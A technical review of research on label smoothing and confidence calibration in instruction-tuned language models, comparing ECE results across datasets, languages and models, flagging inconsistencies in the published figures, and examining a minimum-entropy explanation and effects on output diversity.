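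The table gives ECE on MMLU.

| Instruction data | Model | ECE, ordinary targets | ECE, ε = 0.1 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 0.134 | 0.094 | 30% |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 0.113 | 0.073 | 35% |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 | 0.125 | 64% |
| Tulu3 | Mistral 7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 71% |
| Tulu3 | Llama 3 8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 76% |
| Tulu3 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 94% |
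| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 0.071 | 0.014 | 80% |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 0.038 | 0.016 | 58% |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 0.353 | 0.016 | 95% |

Gemma 2 2B gained most because it was by far the most overconfident. After ordinary tuning on Tulu3, it answered 53% of the MMLU questions correctly. Its ECE of 0.341 implies an average confidence of about 87%, if it was overconfident at every confidence level. With smoothing, its average confidence was within two percentage points of its accuracy.

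For the two larger models, smoothing removed only about a third of the calibration error after training on Alpaca. The choice of instruction data mattered at least as much. Llama 3 8B was better calibrated after training without smoothing on Tulu3 (ECE 0.050) or OpenHermes (0.038) than after training with smoothing on Alpaca (0.073). Huang and colleagues do not explain why Alpaca led to worse calibration.

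On ARC-Easy, smoothing lowered ECE in all nine comparisons, from 0.058–0.131 to 0.029–0.071. ECE also fell in every comparison on HellaSwag, but those results are less informative. In seven of the nine cases, the unsmoothed model answered fewer than 38% of the HellaSwag questions correctly, and even a model that guesses, getting 25% right, can have a low ECE. Accuracy on the three tests changed by about one percentage point at most.

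Huang and colleagues also chart further calibration measures for six models at a smoothing rate of 0.2. One of these, static calibration error, covers the probability of every answer option instead of only the chosen one. They report that smoothing could reduce calibration error in all six, although it did little for some small models with large vocabularies.

### Calibration in other languages

For the multilingual study, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same three collections, whose text is mainly in well-resourced languages. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has about 14,000 four-option questions in each of 42 languages, and on MMLU-ProX, which has about 12,000 questions with up to ten options in each of 29 languages. These tests show whether label smoothing on one set of languages also limits the models' confidence when they answer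 questions in languages absent from the fine-tuning data.

They computed the model's perplexity for each candidate answer and normalized the results into probabilities. More likely text has lower perplexity, so the normalization has to turn lower perplexities into higher probabilities. The paper gives no formula for this step, but one simple method is to divide 1 by each perplexity and rescale the results so they add up to 1. Perplexities of 2, 4, 4 and 8 would then give probabilities of 0.44, 0.22, 0.22 and 0.11, and the model's confidence would be 0.44.

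At the optimum, label smoothing lowers the probabilities of all plausible answers by the same proportion, and rescaling cancels this effect under either scoring method. The gains in both studies must therefore come from changes in the ratios between the options' probabilities, which can happen when training stops before reaching the optimum.

The next table gives ECE on GlobalMMLU, summarized over all languages.

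| Instruction data | Model | Before tuning | Ordinary targets | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.192 | 0.159 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.162 | 0.131 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.242 | 0.170 |
| Tulu3 | Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Tulu3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| Tulu3 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
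| OpenHermes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |

Ordinary instruction tuning worsened calibration in every row. After Tulu3 and OpenHermes, smoothing brought ECE to within about 0.015 of the pretrained model's level, and Gemma 2 2B ended up slightly better calibrated than before tuning. After Alpaca, most of the increase in ECE remained. The gains were generally smaller on MMLU-ProX, where smoothing lowered Mistral 7B's ECE after OpenHermes from 0.132 to 0.113, for example.

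Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with Yoruba, a West African language absent from the tuning data. Before tuning, Gemma 2 2B answered 27.6% of the Yoruba questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.068. Ordinary tuning on OpenHermes raised accuracy only to 29.6% but raised ECE to 0.240, because the model became much more confident with little gain in accuracy. With smoothing, accuracy was 29.0% and ECE was 0.065. Random guessing would score 25%, so the lower ECE mostly reflects a return to spreading probability almost evenly over the four options. That is appropriate when a model cannot identify the correct answer, but it does not help users find it.

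### Uneven and reversed results

GlobalMMLU extends MMLU, so its English questions allow a rough check of one study against the other. Two models have the same name in both studies.

| Instruction data | Model | MMLU, 2025 study | English GlobalMMLU, 2026 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.234 → 0.158 |
| Tulu3 | Mistral 7B | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.110 → 0.095 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 0.071 → 0.014 | 0.071 → 0.022 |
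| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.249 → 0.139 |
| Tulu3 | Gemma 2 2B | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.174 → 0.043 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 0.353 → 0.016 | 0.311 → 0.045 |

Smoothing lowered ECE in all six pairs, but by different amounts. For Mistral 7B fine-tuned on Tulu3, it cut ECE by 71% in the 2025 study and by 14% in the 2026 study. The two studies used different scoring methods and searched different learning rates, and either could explain the gap. Smoothing will therefore probably improve calibration in English, but these results don't reliably predict by how much.

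In the appendix to the multilingual study, Huang and colleagues give results for individual languages and for ε = 0.2. The least consistent model is Mistral 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca.

| Language | ECE, ordinary targets | ECE, ε = 0.1 | ECE, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.144 | 0.204 | 0.321 |
| Czech | 0.196 | 0.231 | 0.285 |
| Spanish | 0.213 | 0.219 | 0.255 |
| German | 0.204 | 0.183 | 0.257 |
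| English | 0.234 | 0.158 | 0.164 |
| Arabic | 0.331 | 0.216 | 0.176 |
| Yoruba | 0.176 | 0.075 | 0.075 |

In Amharic, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level of guessing, while ECE more than doubled. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 39% without smoothing to about 57% at ε = 0.2. This is the opposite of the intended effect. The loss penalizes confidence only on the training text, so it does not guarantee lower confidence in a language absent from that text. Differences between training runs are another possible cause. The tables give one figure per setting and no range across runs, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

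Label smoothing also worsened calibration by smaller amounts in other settings. After fine-tuning on OpenHermes, smoothing at ε = 0.1 raised the ECE of Mistral 7B by between 0.002 and 0.013 in Arabic, Bengali, Persian and Greek, from baselines already below 0.06. In Yoruba, it raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on OpenHermes from 0.054 to 0.065 and that of Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned on Alpaca from 0.141 to 0.149. Smoothing has little to correct when a model is only slightly overconfident, and it can push an underconfident model's confidence further below its accuracy.

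The usual smoothing rate, ε = 0.1, was not clearly the best. On the English questions, ε = 0.2 gave a lower ECE in five of the nine combinations, including all three that used Tulu3. In the other four, its ECE was higher by at most 0.007.

### Errors and inconsistencies in the published figures

In the 2025 results, the HellaSwag rows for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B after fine-tuning on Alpaca are identical. Without smoothing, both rows list an accuracy of 0.302, an ECE of 0.127 and a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error of 0.160. With smoothing, the values are 0.304, 0.087 and 0.124. Two different models are very unlikely to have the same six figures to three decimal places, so one row is probably a copying error. The same rows appear in the conference slides.

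The RMS column has a broader problem. RMS calibration error squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root:

RMS = √(Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × (accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin)²).

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so with the same bins RMS cannot be smaller than ECE. For example, two bins that hold 40% and 60% of the answers, with gaps of 0.10 and 0.23, give an ECE of 0.18 and an RMS of 0.19. But for Gemma 2 2B after Tulu3, Huang and colleagues report an ECE of 0.341 on MMLU and an RMS of 0.177.

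The multilingual paper defines ECE with bins of equal width and RMS with bins of varying width, which could explain small differences but is unlikely to explain one this large. If a model is overconfident in every ECE bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and its RMS is at least that large however the bins are drawn. The RMS figures therefore probably come from a different formula or an error in the code. In the multilingual summary, Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned on OpenHermes has an RMS of 0.071, but the language tables give 0.156 for Amharic, 0.173 for German and 0.184 for Arabic. ECE is the safer figure to use from both papers.

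The multilingual summary of MMLU-ProX also conflicts with the language tables. For Llama 3.1 8B after OpenHermes, the summary gives an ECE of 0.159 without smoothing and 0.153 with it, so smoothing appears to have almost no effect. In the tables for twelve languages, including English, German and Arabic, smoothing lowers ECE from 0.27–0.42 to 0.08–0.11. The other 17 languages would need an average ECE of about 0.04 without smoothing to bring the overall average down to 0.159. ECE falls with smoothing in both the summary and these tables, but the size of the effect on this test is unknown.

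### Prior knowledge as a cause of overconfidence

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trace overconfidence to training examples that the model could already answer. They first sorted the training examples into known and unknown. They put ten different sets of four solved examples before each question and sampled the model's answers at temperatures of 0 and 0.5. An example counted as known if the temperature-0 answers were always right, and as unknown if no answer was right at either temperature. They left out the rest.

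They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of equal size drawn from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, and varied the mix from entirely unknown to entirely known examples. Calibration worsened as the share of known examples grew, both on OpenBookQA and on two tests not in the training data. Replacing a fifth of the unknown examples with known ones was enough to worsen calibration. The pattern also appeared in Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and when training updated all of the model's parameters instead of a small added set.

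This may be because training on known examples kept raising the model's confidence after its accuracy on the OpenBookQA test stopped rising, at about 200 steps. On unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. Guo and colleagues described confidence rising without accuracy in image classifiers that had learned their training examples, but a pretrained model can show this pattern from the first step on examples it already knows.

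Training on known examples also made the model's confidence less informative. Its average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. After 600 steps, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.77 for the model trained on known examples and 0.85 for the one trained on unknown examples.

The experiment does not fully separate prior knowledge from difficulty, since questions that a model always answers correctly also tend to be easy. Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Filling a dataset with unfamiliar facts is also risky, because earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning on new knowledge can lead models to make things up.

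### Smoothing only the examples a model already knows

Wang and colleagues' alternative, CogCalib, keeps all the data but restrains confidence only on known examples. Repeated sampling would be too slow during training, so CogCalib identifies these by the model's current loss on each example. If the loss is below a threshold, it treats the example as known and adds a penalty, which can be label smoothing, the margin-based version proposed by Liu and colleagues, or the confidence penalty. Otherwise it uses ordinary cross-entropy. It updates the threshold during training with a small set of examples. For Llama 3 8B, this method correctly sorted about 99% of multiple-choice examples and 84% of those with free-form answers.

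Wang and colleagues include ordinary label smoothing, applied to every example, only as a baseline in a chart without numbers. Both this and smoothing a random selection of examples did worse than selective smoothing on accuracy and calibration. They attribute the lower accuracy to the unknown examples. Adding a confidence penalty or smoothing consistently lowered accuracy on other tests when they trained on 1,000 unknown examples from MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, but made little difference when they trained on 1,000 known examples. The chart is independent evidence that smoothing every example is not the best option, but it gives no figures to compare with those of Huang and colleagues.

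The table gives the selective smoothing results for Llama 3 8B, trained and tested separately on each task with ε = 0.1. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and in Winogrande the model chooses which of two words fits a sentence. The small and medium versions of Winogrande differ in the amount of training data.

| Task | ECE, ordinary targets | ECE, selective smoothing | Accuracy, selective smoothing | Distance of accuracy from 90% |
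|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.095 | 0.020 | 90.2% | 0.2 points |
| OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.025 | 85.6% | 4.4 points |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.148 | 0.041 | 84.5% | 5.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.165 | 0.048 | 81.6% | 8.4 points |
| Winogrande, small | 0.205 | 0.089 | 80.1% | 9.9 points |

The last column points to a simple explanation for much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues define confidence on these tasks as the highest probability for the first output token, without rescaling over the answer options. Smoothing at ε = 0.1 directly pulls that probability towards 0.9. ECE should therefore be lower the closer accuracy is to 90%, and the five tasks fall in exactly that order. Qwen2.5 7B is an exception, with an ECE above 0.05 on OpenBookQA despite an accuracy of 91.6%. Still, the pattern suggests that part of the gain comes from a fixed ceiling on confidence that suits some tasks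 better than others, rather than from a better estimate of which answers are right.

A fixed ceiling on confidence helps less on harder questions. Wang and colleagues tested the model trained on OpenBookQA on four groups of MMLU subjects: business, culture, history and psychology. Ordinary training gave ECEs of 0.176 to 0.234, and selective smoothing gave 0.098 to 0.148. The error fell by roughly 40%, but the model was still clearly miscalibrated.

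This paper has a copying error too. Its table for Mistral 7B on unfamiliar tests has the same figures as its table for Llama 2 13B. The Mistral table gives an ECE of 0.209 for ordinary training on OpenBookQA, but the paper reports 0.259 for Mistral elsewhere. The results on unfamiliar tests therefore cover one model fewer than the paper suggests.

### The limits of multiple-choice calibration

A multiple-choice test lists the possible answers and marks exactly one as correct. An open question has no such list, and its correct answer can be worded in many ways. A chat model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", so the probability of a correct answer is spread over all these wordings. A low ECE over four options does not show that the model gives a sensible total probability to the correct wordings of an open answer.

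Wang and colleagues also trained on two tasks closer to free text, HotpotQA, where the model writes a short answer, and a version of MedMCQA without the answer options. For long text, they measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L) for an answer of L tokens. For Llama 3 8B trained on HotpotQA, selective smoothing lowered the ECE on six other tests from a range of 0.127–0.288 to 0.042–0.151.

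This measure becomes less useful as answers get longer. Suppose a 20-token sentence contains a doubtful date that depends on a single token with a probability of 0.30, and the other 19 tokens each have a probability of 0.99. The geometric mean is still 0.93, which hides the doubt about the date. Smoothing lowers the probabilities of easy and doubtful tokens alike, so it can reduce the average without showing which part of the sentence is doubtful.

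Users more often see confidence expressed in words, such as "90% sure". Huang and colleagues discuss such statements but did not test them, and note that researchers do not yet know whether the statements reflect a model's real confidence. Smoothing changes token probabilities, including those of the tokens in "90%". A model could have well-calibrated probabilities for the answer options and still write "90% sure" after answers that are right half the time.

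The calibration scores in the two studies by Huang and colleagues also do not show whether smoothing makes a language model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as it often did in image classifiers. Researchers could check this by computing AUROC from the same option probabilities, without further training.

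## Why smoothing helps less in some small models with large vocabularies

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same instruction data. They found that label smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the 8B model but did much less for the 3B and 1B models. All three have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, but the smaller models have a smaller hidden size, which is the number of values in the vector from which a model computes its logits. The hidden size is 4,096 in the 8B model, 3,072 in the 3B model and 2,048 in the 1B model.

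Huang and colleagues conclude that small models with large vocabularies have trouble becoming overconfident, so smoothing has little to correct. They base this on a minimum entropy for the model's predictions, which depends on model size and vocabulary size. However, this minimum is probably too close to zero to affect real models, and the results for Gemma 2 2B do not fit the explanation.

### From hidden size to a minimum entropy

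To compute its logits, a language model multiplies a hidden vector h by an output matrix C, which holds one vector for each token. Let D be the hidden size, σ_h the largest size that any entry of h can have, and σ_C the most by which C can lengthen a vector. The length of h is then at most σ_h√D, which limits the length of the whole list of logits u:

‖u‖ ≤ σ_C σ_h √D = ρ√D, where ρ = σ_C σ_h.

A list of logits with limited length can only make a model so confident. Its entropy is lowest when one token has a high logit and all the others share the same low one. The gap between the two values is then

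g = ρ√(DV/(V − 1)),

which is almost exactly ρ√D when the vocabulary size V is large. Putting these logits through the softmax gives the minimum entropy:

H_min = ln(1 + (V − 1)e^(−g)) + g(V − 1)e^(−g) / (1 + (V − 1)e^(−g)).

In the "Name a fruit." example, the logits 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2 form a vector of length 4.36 and give an entropy of 0.91 nats. The lowest possible entropy for a vector of that length is 0.17 nats, with a probability of 0.97 on "apple".

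When g is well above ln V, the minimum is close to V(1 + g)e^(−g). With ρ fixed, this minimum rises in proportion to the vocabulary size and falls almost exponentially with √D. Huang and colleagues infer that a small hidden size and a large vocabulary keep a model's predictions spread out, which leaves no overconfidence for smoothing to correct.

### The value of ρ at which the limit disappears

Whether the minimum matters in practice depends on ρ. The table gives the minimum entropy for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a hidden size of 2,048, where the maximum possible entropy is 12.45 nats.

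| Largest possible gap | ρ | Highest possible probability | Minimum entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 11.74 |
| 12.5 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 6.77 |
| 15 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
| 17.5 | 0.39 | 0.994 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.9995 | 0.01 |

The limit starts to weaken at a gap of about 12.5, where ρ is 0.28, and has almost disappeared at a gap of 17.5. The explanation therefore works only if ρ is below about 0.4 in the small models. Huang and colleagues plot the minimum for different vocabulary and hidden sizes but don't report a measured value of ρ.

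Other researchers have measured parts of it. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that the final hidden vector has a length of around 140 in Llama 3.1 8B and 300 to 330 in Qwen 2.5 7B. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) computes the singular values of the output matrix for ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The largest of these values is σ_C, but Xu reports them only relative to each model's median.

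The hidden vector's length still allows a rough check for Llama 3.1 8B. To give one token a probability of 0.99 in a vocabulary of 128,256, a model needs a gap of 16.4. With a hidden vector of length 140, the limit permits this gap if σ_C is at least 0.117. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared lengths of all the token vectors, so

σ_C ≥ m√(V/D),

where m is the root-mean-square length of the token vectors. For this model, √(V/D) is 5.6, so an m of only 0.021 is enough. A token vector that short could change a logit by at most 0.021 × 140, or about 3. If typical token vectors in Llama 3.1 8B can change a logit by more than that, the limit has practically no effect on it.

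By the same inequality, a larger vocabulary can lower the minimum entropy, making it easier for a model to be confident. Huang and colleagues conclude that a larger vocabulary raises the minimum, but they hold ρ fixed while V grows, and adding tokens also enlarges C. Doubling the vocabulary with similar token vectors multiplies σ_C by √2. For example, if a model with 128,000 tokens has a largest possible gap of 17, its minimum entropy is 0.095 nats. With 256,000 tokens, the gap rises to 24 and the minimum falls to about 0.0002 nats.

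Real logit vectors also seem to be much longer than the theorem requires. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) take 1.69 nats as an upper estimate of the average entropy of the next token in real text, and calculate that 32,000 normally distributed logits need a standard deviation of about 6.9 to produce it. A vector of such logits has a Euclidean length of about 1,230, while the shortest vector with the same entropy has a length of about 12. Real logits may not follow a normal distribution, so this comparison is only illustrative.

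Measured token probabilities in large-vocabulary models also fall steeply with rank. *Cut Your Losses in Large-Vocabulary Language Models* (2024), a paper on saving memory during training, reports that the average probability is so low by about the 50th most likely token that its method can skip that token's gradient.

### Why the limit barely affects multiple-choice confidence

The minimum entropy applies to the whole vocabulary, but Huang and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU after rescaling the probabilities of only the four answer letters. Their measurement therefore leaves out the many unlikely tokens that create the minimum.

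Suppose that the largest possible gap is 10. With 256,000 tokens, the top token can have a probability of only 0.08. But if that token is the letter A and the other three letters are 10 below it, the rescaled confidence in A is

1 / (1 + 3e^(−10)) = 0.9999.

A gap of only 3 would give a confidence of 0.87, so a model could be extremely overconfident on MMLU even if the limit kept its next-token entropy close to the maximum.

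Xu's experiments suggest a related weakness in using the length of the logit vector. The choice between "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the" depends on the difference between two logits, which can be small compared with the length of the whole vector. Xu altered the final hidden vector along the directions that the output matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length but changed the prediction several times as much on average. The value of σ_C describes the direction that the matrix amplifies most, so it is a poor guide to how sharply a model separates its leading candidates.

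### The counterexample of Gemma 2 2B

Google's Gemma 2 2B should be hard to make overconfident because it has a small hidden size and one of the largest vocabularies. *Gemma 2* (2024), the model family's technical report, lists a hidden size of 2,304 and a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens. The next table compares Gemma 2 2B with the Llama models and the first-generation Gemma 2B. The last column gives the minimum ρ at which each model can assign a probability of 0.99 to one token.

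| Model | Vocabulary | Hidden size | ρ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | about 256,000 | 2,048 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128,256 | 2,048 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 256,128 | 2,304 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128,256 | 3,072 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 0.26 |

Gemma 2 2B was the most overconfident model in the main English results and gained the most from smoothing. If ρ were similar across models, it should have behaved like Llama 3.2 1B instead.

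The multilingual experiments show the same pattern. Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of the answer options on GlobalMMLU before and after ordinary tuning on OpenHermes. Entropy fell most in the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, from 1.79 to 0.95. It fell from 1.86 to 1.56 in Mistral 7B and from 1.59 to 1.35 in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 2 2B was well calibrated before tuning, so its overconfidence must have developed during tuning.

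The two Gemma models are useful to compare because they use the same tokenizer and have nearly the same hidden size. Huang and colleagues' conference slides chart several calibration errors on a scale of 0 to 100. The axis labels reach only 9 for Gemma 2B but 30 for Gemma 2 2B. A 6% difference in the ρ each model needs is unlikely to explain such a large gap in calibration error.

### Logit soft-capping

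Huang and colleagues attribute the exception to soft-capping, which Gemma 2 applies to its final logits:

capped logit = 30 × tanh(logit / 30).

Tanh rises steeply near zero and flattens towards −1 and 1, so the capped logits stay between −30 and 30. A logit of 10 becomes 9.6, a logit of 20 becomes 17.5 and a logit of 40 becomes 26.1. Huang and colleagues argue that the cap reduces the minimum entropy by changing σ_h, and so allows a small model to become overconfident.

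For a model with fixed parameters, capping has the opposite effect. The slope of the capping function is never greater than 1, so it brings logits closer together. For example, logits of 40 and 20 are 20 apart before capping and 8.6 apart afterwards. This lowers confidence in the top token and raises entropy. The cap is applied after the output matrix, so it does not change σ_h, which describes the hidden vector.

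Huang and colleagues correctly note that a softmax temperature below 1 lowers the minimum entropy, but it does so by moving the logits further apart, and capping never does that. The minimum entropy that the cap itself imposes is negligible, at about 10⁻¹⁹ nats for Gemma 2's vocabulary, because the cap allows logit gaps of up to 60.

Capping could still have an indirect effect. Google trained Gemma 2 with the cap in place, so the model may have learned larger raw logits to compensate, and these might respond differently to fine-tuning. But Google also gave Gemma 2 2B a deeper network than its predecessor and trained it by distillation from a larger model. It scored 52.2% on MMLU before instruction tuning, compared with 42.3% for its predecessor. Any of these differences could affect how its confidence changes during fine-tuning.

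Researchers could test the direct effect of the cap without any training. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a study of how changes to a model's hidden states affect its output, compares Gemma 2 with and without the final cap while keeping the weights, inputs and hidden states the same. Running the fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on MMLU with and without the cap would show how much the cap changes its confidence. Because capping shrinks every gap between logits, removing the cap should make the model more confident.

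### Other explanations for the Llama results

The smaller Llama models may have gained little because they had little calibration error to begin with. In the slides, the axis labels for Llama 3.2 1B reach only 6 points out of 100, so smoothing could not have lowered its error by close to the 32 points it removed from Gemma 2 2B on Tulu3. This explanation agrees with the last step of the argument by Huang and colleagues, but it does not require a minimum entropy. It fits the 3B model less well, because that model's axis labels reach 7.5, close to the 8 for the 8B model, although the charts combine several measures and do not give exact values.

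The learning rate could explain why some models became less overconfident. Huang and colleagues chose one of four rates for each model but did not publish their choices. If the 1B model had a low rate or too few training steps, fine-tuning might have changed it too little to make it overconfident.

Smaller models also know less before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues traced overconfidence to examples the model could already answer, and a 1B model can probably answer fewer of the examples in an instruction dataset than an 8B model. But less prior knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 2B knew less than Llama 3 8B (66.6% on MMLU before tuning) and still became much more overconfident.

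The following experiments would help distinguish between these explanations. The first requires only an existing fine-tuned model, and the others would each need several training runs per setting.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum entropy | Record the lowest next-token entropy of the 1B model on ordinary text | Entropy never comes close to zero, even where the next token is obvious |
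| Learning rate | Fine-tune every Llama model at all four rates, with and without smoothing | The 1B model becomes overconfident at higher rates, and smoothing then helps it |
| Amount of tuning | Measure ECE throughout a longer run | The 1B model becomes overconfident later than the 8B model |
| Prior knowledge | Train each model only on examples it can already answer | The difference between model sizes shrinks |
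| Soft-capping | Fine-tune Gemma 2 2B with and without the cap | Overconfidence after tuning is much lower without the cap |

The entropy measurement is the simplest because the minimum applies to every context. If the 1B model gives even one token a probability of 0.999, such as the last piece of a common name, its minimum entropy must be below about 0.02 nats. In that case, hidden size and vocabulary would not be what prevents it from becoming overconfident.

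## Measured entropy and the quality of sampled text

Label smoothing slows the loss of entropy during fine-tuning, at least on multiple-choice questions. No published study of a large language model appears to have measured whether the entropy it preserves makes responses more varied. The nearest evidence comes from translation, where smoothing badly damaged the output of plain sampling. Most of the damage disappeared once the decoder suppressed unlikely tokens.

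### Entropy over the answer options

In their multilingual study, Huang and colleagues report the entropy of each model's probabilities for the answer options. The table gives the average entropies on GlobalMMLU, almost certainly in bits, so the maximum for four options is 2. Ordinary tuning lowers the entropy, and the last column shows how much of that loss the smoothed model avoided.

| Instruction data | Model | Before tuning | Ordinary targets | ε = 0.1 | Share of loss avoided |
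|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 1.79 | 0.95 | 1.67 | 86% |
| Tulu3 | Gemma 2 2B | 1.79 | 1.25 | 1.72 | 87% |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.59 | 1.35 | 1.52 | 71% |
| Tulu3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.59 | 1.36 | 1.49 | 55% |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 1.86 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 47% |
| Tulu3 | Mistral 7B | 1.86 | 1.47 | 1.57 | 26% |

Before tuning, Gemma 2 2B had an entropy of 1.79 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about 3.5 options. Ordinary tuning on OpenHermes reduced this to 1.9 options, and tuning with smoothing reduced it to 3.2. The model answered only 37% of the questions correctly after either kind of tuning, so the wider spread matched its accuracy better. Smoothing prevented much less of the drop in entropy in Mistral 7B.

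On MMLU-ProX, which has up to ten options per question, smoothing again gave higher entropy than ordinary tuning in all six comparisons. But ordinary tuning raised the entropy of Llama 3.1 8B rather than lowering it, from 0.39 before tuning to 0.44 on OpenHermes and 0.58 on Tulu3. With smoothing, it rose to 0.83 on OpenHermes and 0.77 on Tulu3, about twice the pretrained level. The OpenHermes figures may be unreliable, because the calibration errors in the same rows conflict with the paper's own tables for individual languages.

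These numbers all measure how a model spreads probability over answer letters. A model that divides its probability between B and C on a history question is uncertain about a fact with one right answer. This uncertainty does not show whether the model would write ten different stories from the same prompt.

### Narrower responses after fine-tuning

Klypa and Cherednichenko provide the broadest evidence that fine-tuning makes a model's complete responses less varied. They trained six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca for one epoch, and sampled ten responses of up to 64 tokens per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. In the Short Stories test, the models write endings for 100 four-sentence story openings. The Small Prompts test has 129 short questions and instructions. The table gives Self-BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100, where higher means less varied.

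| Model | Stories, before tuning | Stories, after | Small Prompts, before tuning | Small Prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 12B | 11.4 | 22.5 | 12.7 | 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 12.3 | 24.5 | 13.9 | 45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | 9.3 | 23.8 | 8.4 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 22.6 | 12.2 | 44.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 13.8 | 24.8 | 17.6 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.9 | 22.3 | 31.5 | 44.9 |

Overlap roughly doubled on the stories for five of the six models, all but Qwen3 8B, and more than tripled on Small Prompts for four. Qwen3 8B's developers had already trained it to reason step by step, and Klypa and Cherednichenko found that before their tuning it still tended to do so, even without an instruction template. Training on UltraFeedback, another public collection of responses, gave similar results.

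Some of the lost variety was probably of little value to readers. A language model judge rated the tuned models' responses higher on both tests, by 0.3 to 1.7 points out of 5. Incoherent or off-topic responses share few phrases with one another, so they lower Self-BLEU without giving readers more choice. Klypa and Cherednichenko also ran NoveltyBench, which counts responses that differ in substance, but they report no scores for the models before tuning. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that wording narrowed than that content did.

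The size of the drop also depends on how researchers measure it. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared 32 responses to each of 100 questions from Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning. Self-BLEU rose only from 26.4 to 28.9, and a semantic diversity score fell from 14.2 to 13.9. They gave the pretrained model five solved examples in its prompt, which they think restricted its output. Klypa and Cherednichenko's score for the same model on Small Prompts rose from 12.2 to 44.5. Training data is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies, since Klypa and Cherednichenko's score was 42.8 when they tuned the model on UltraFeedback.

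Neither group tested label smoothing. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared ordinary training with four other losses, and Li and colleagues compared it with weight decay, noise added to the inputs, an entropy bonus and their own loss, GEM. Nobody appears to have measured NoveltyBench scores, the number of distinct responses or semantic diversity for a large language model fine-tuned with and without label smoothing.

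Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) write in *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing* that label smoothing can ease the poor diversity caused by overconfidence but does not adapt to context. They instead use a second, small decoder to estimate a separate soft target for each position in a reply, so the probability moved to other words can depend on the context.

### Stray tokens in plain sampling

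Plain sampling from the smoothed optimum draws a tail token with probability ε at each step. A sample of n tokens therefore contains nε tail tokens on average, and it contains none with probability (1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.1, a 100-token sample would contain about ten stray tokens, and only about one sample in 38,000 would have none. With ε = 0.01, the expected number falls to one, and 37% of samples would have none.

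A single stray token can also spoil the text after it. Hewitt, Manning and Liang show this in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. They mixed its predictions with a uniform distribution, as label smoothing does with the training target. The text was locally coherent until the sampler picked a word that had never followed the preceding four in the training data. The model had no record of the new sequence, so it could only draw more words from the uniform distribution, and the output became nonsense. A neural network can generalize to unfamiliar contexts, so it should recover more easily.

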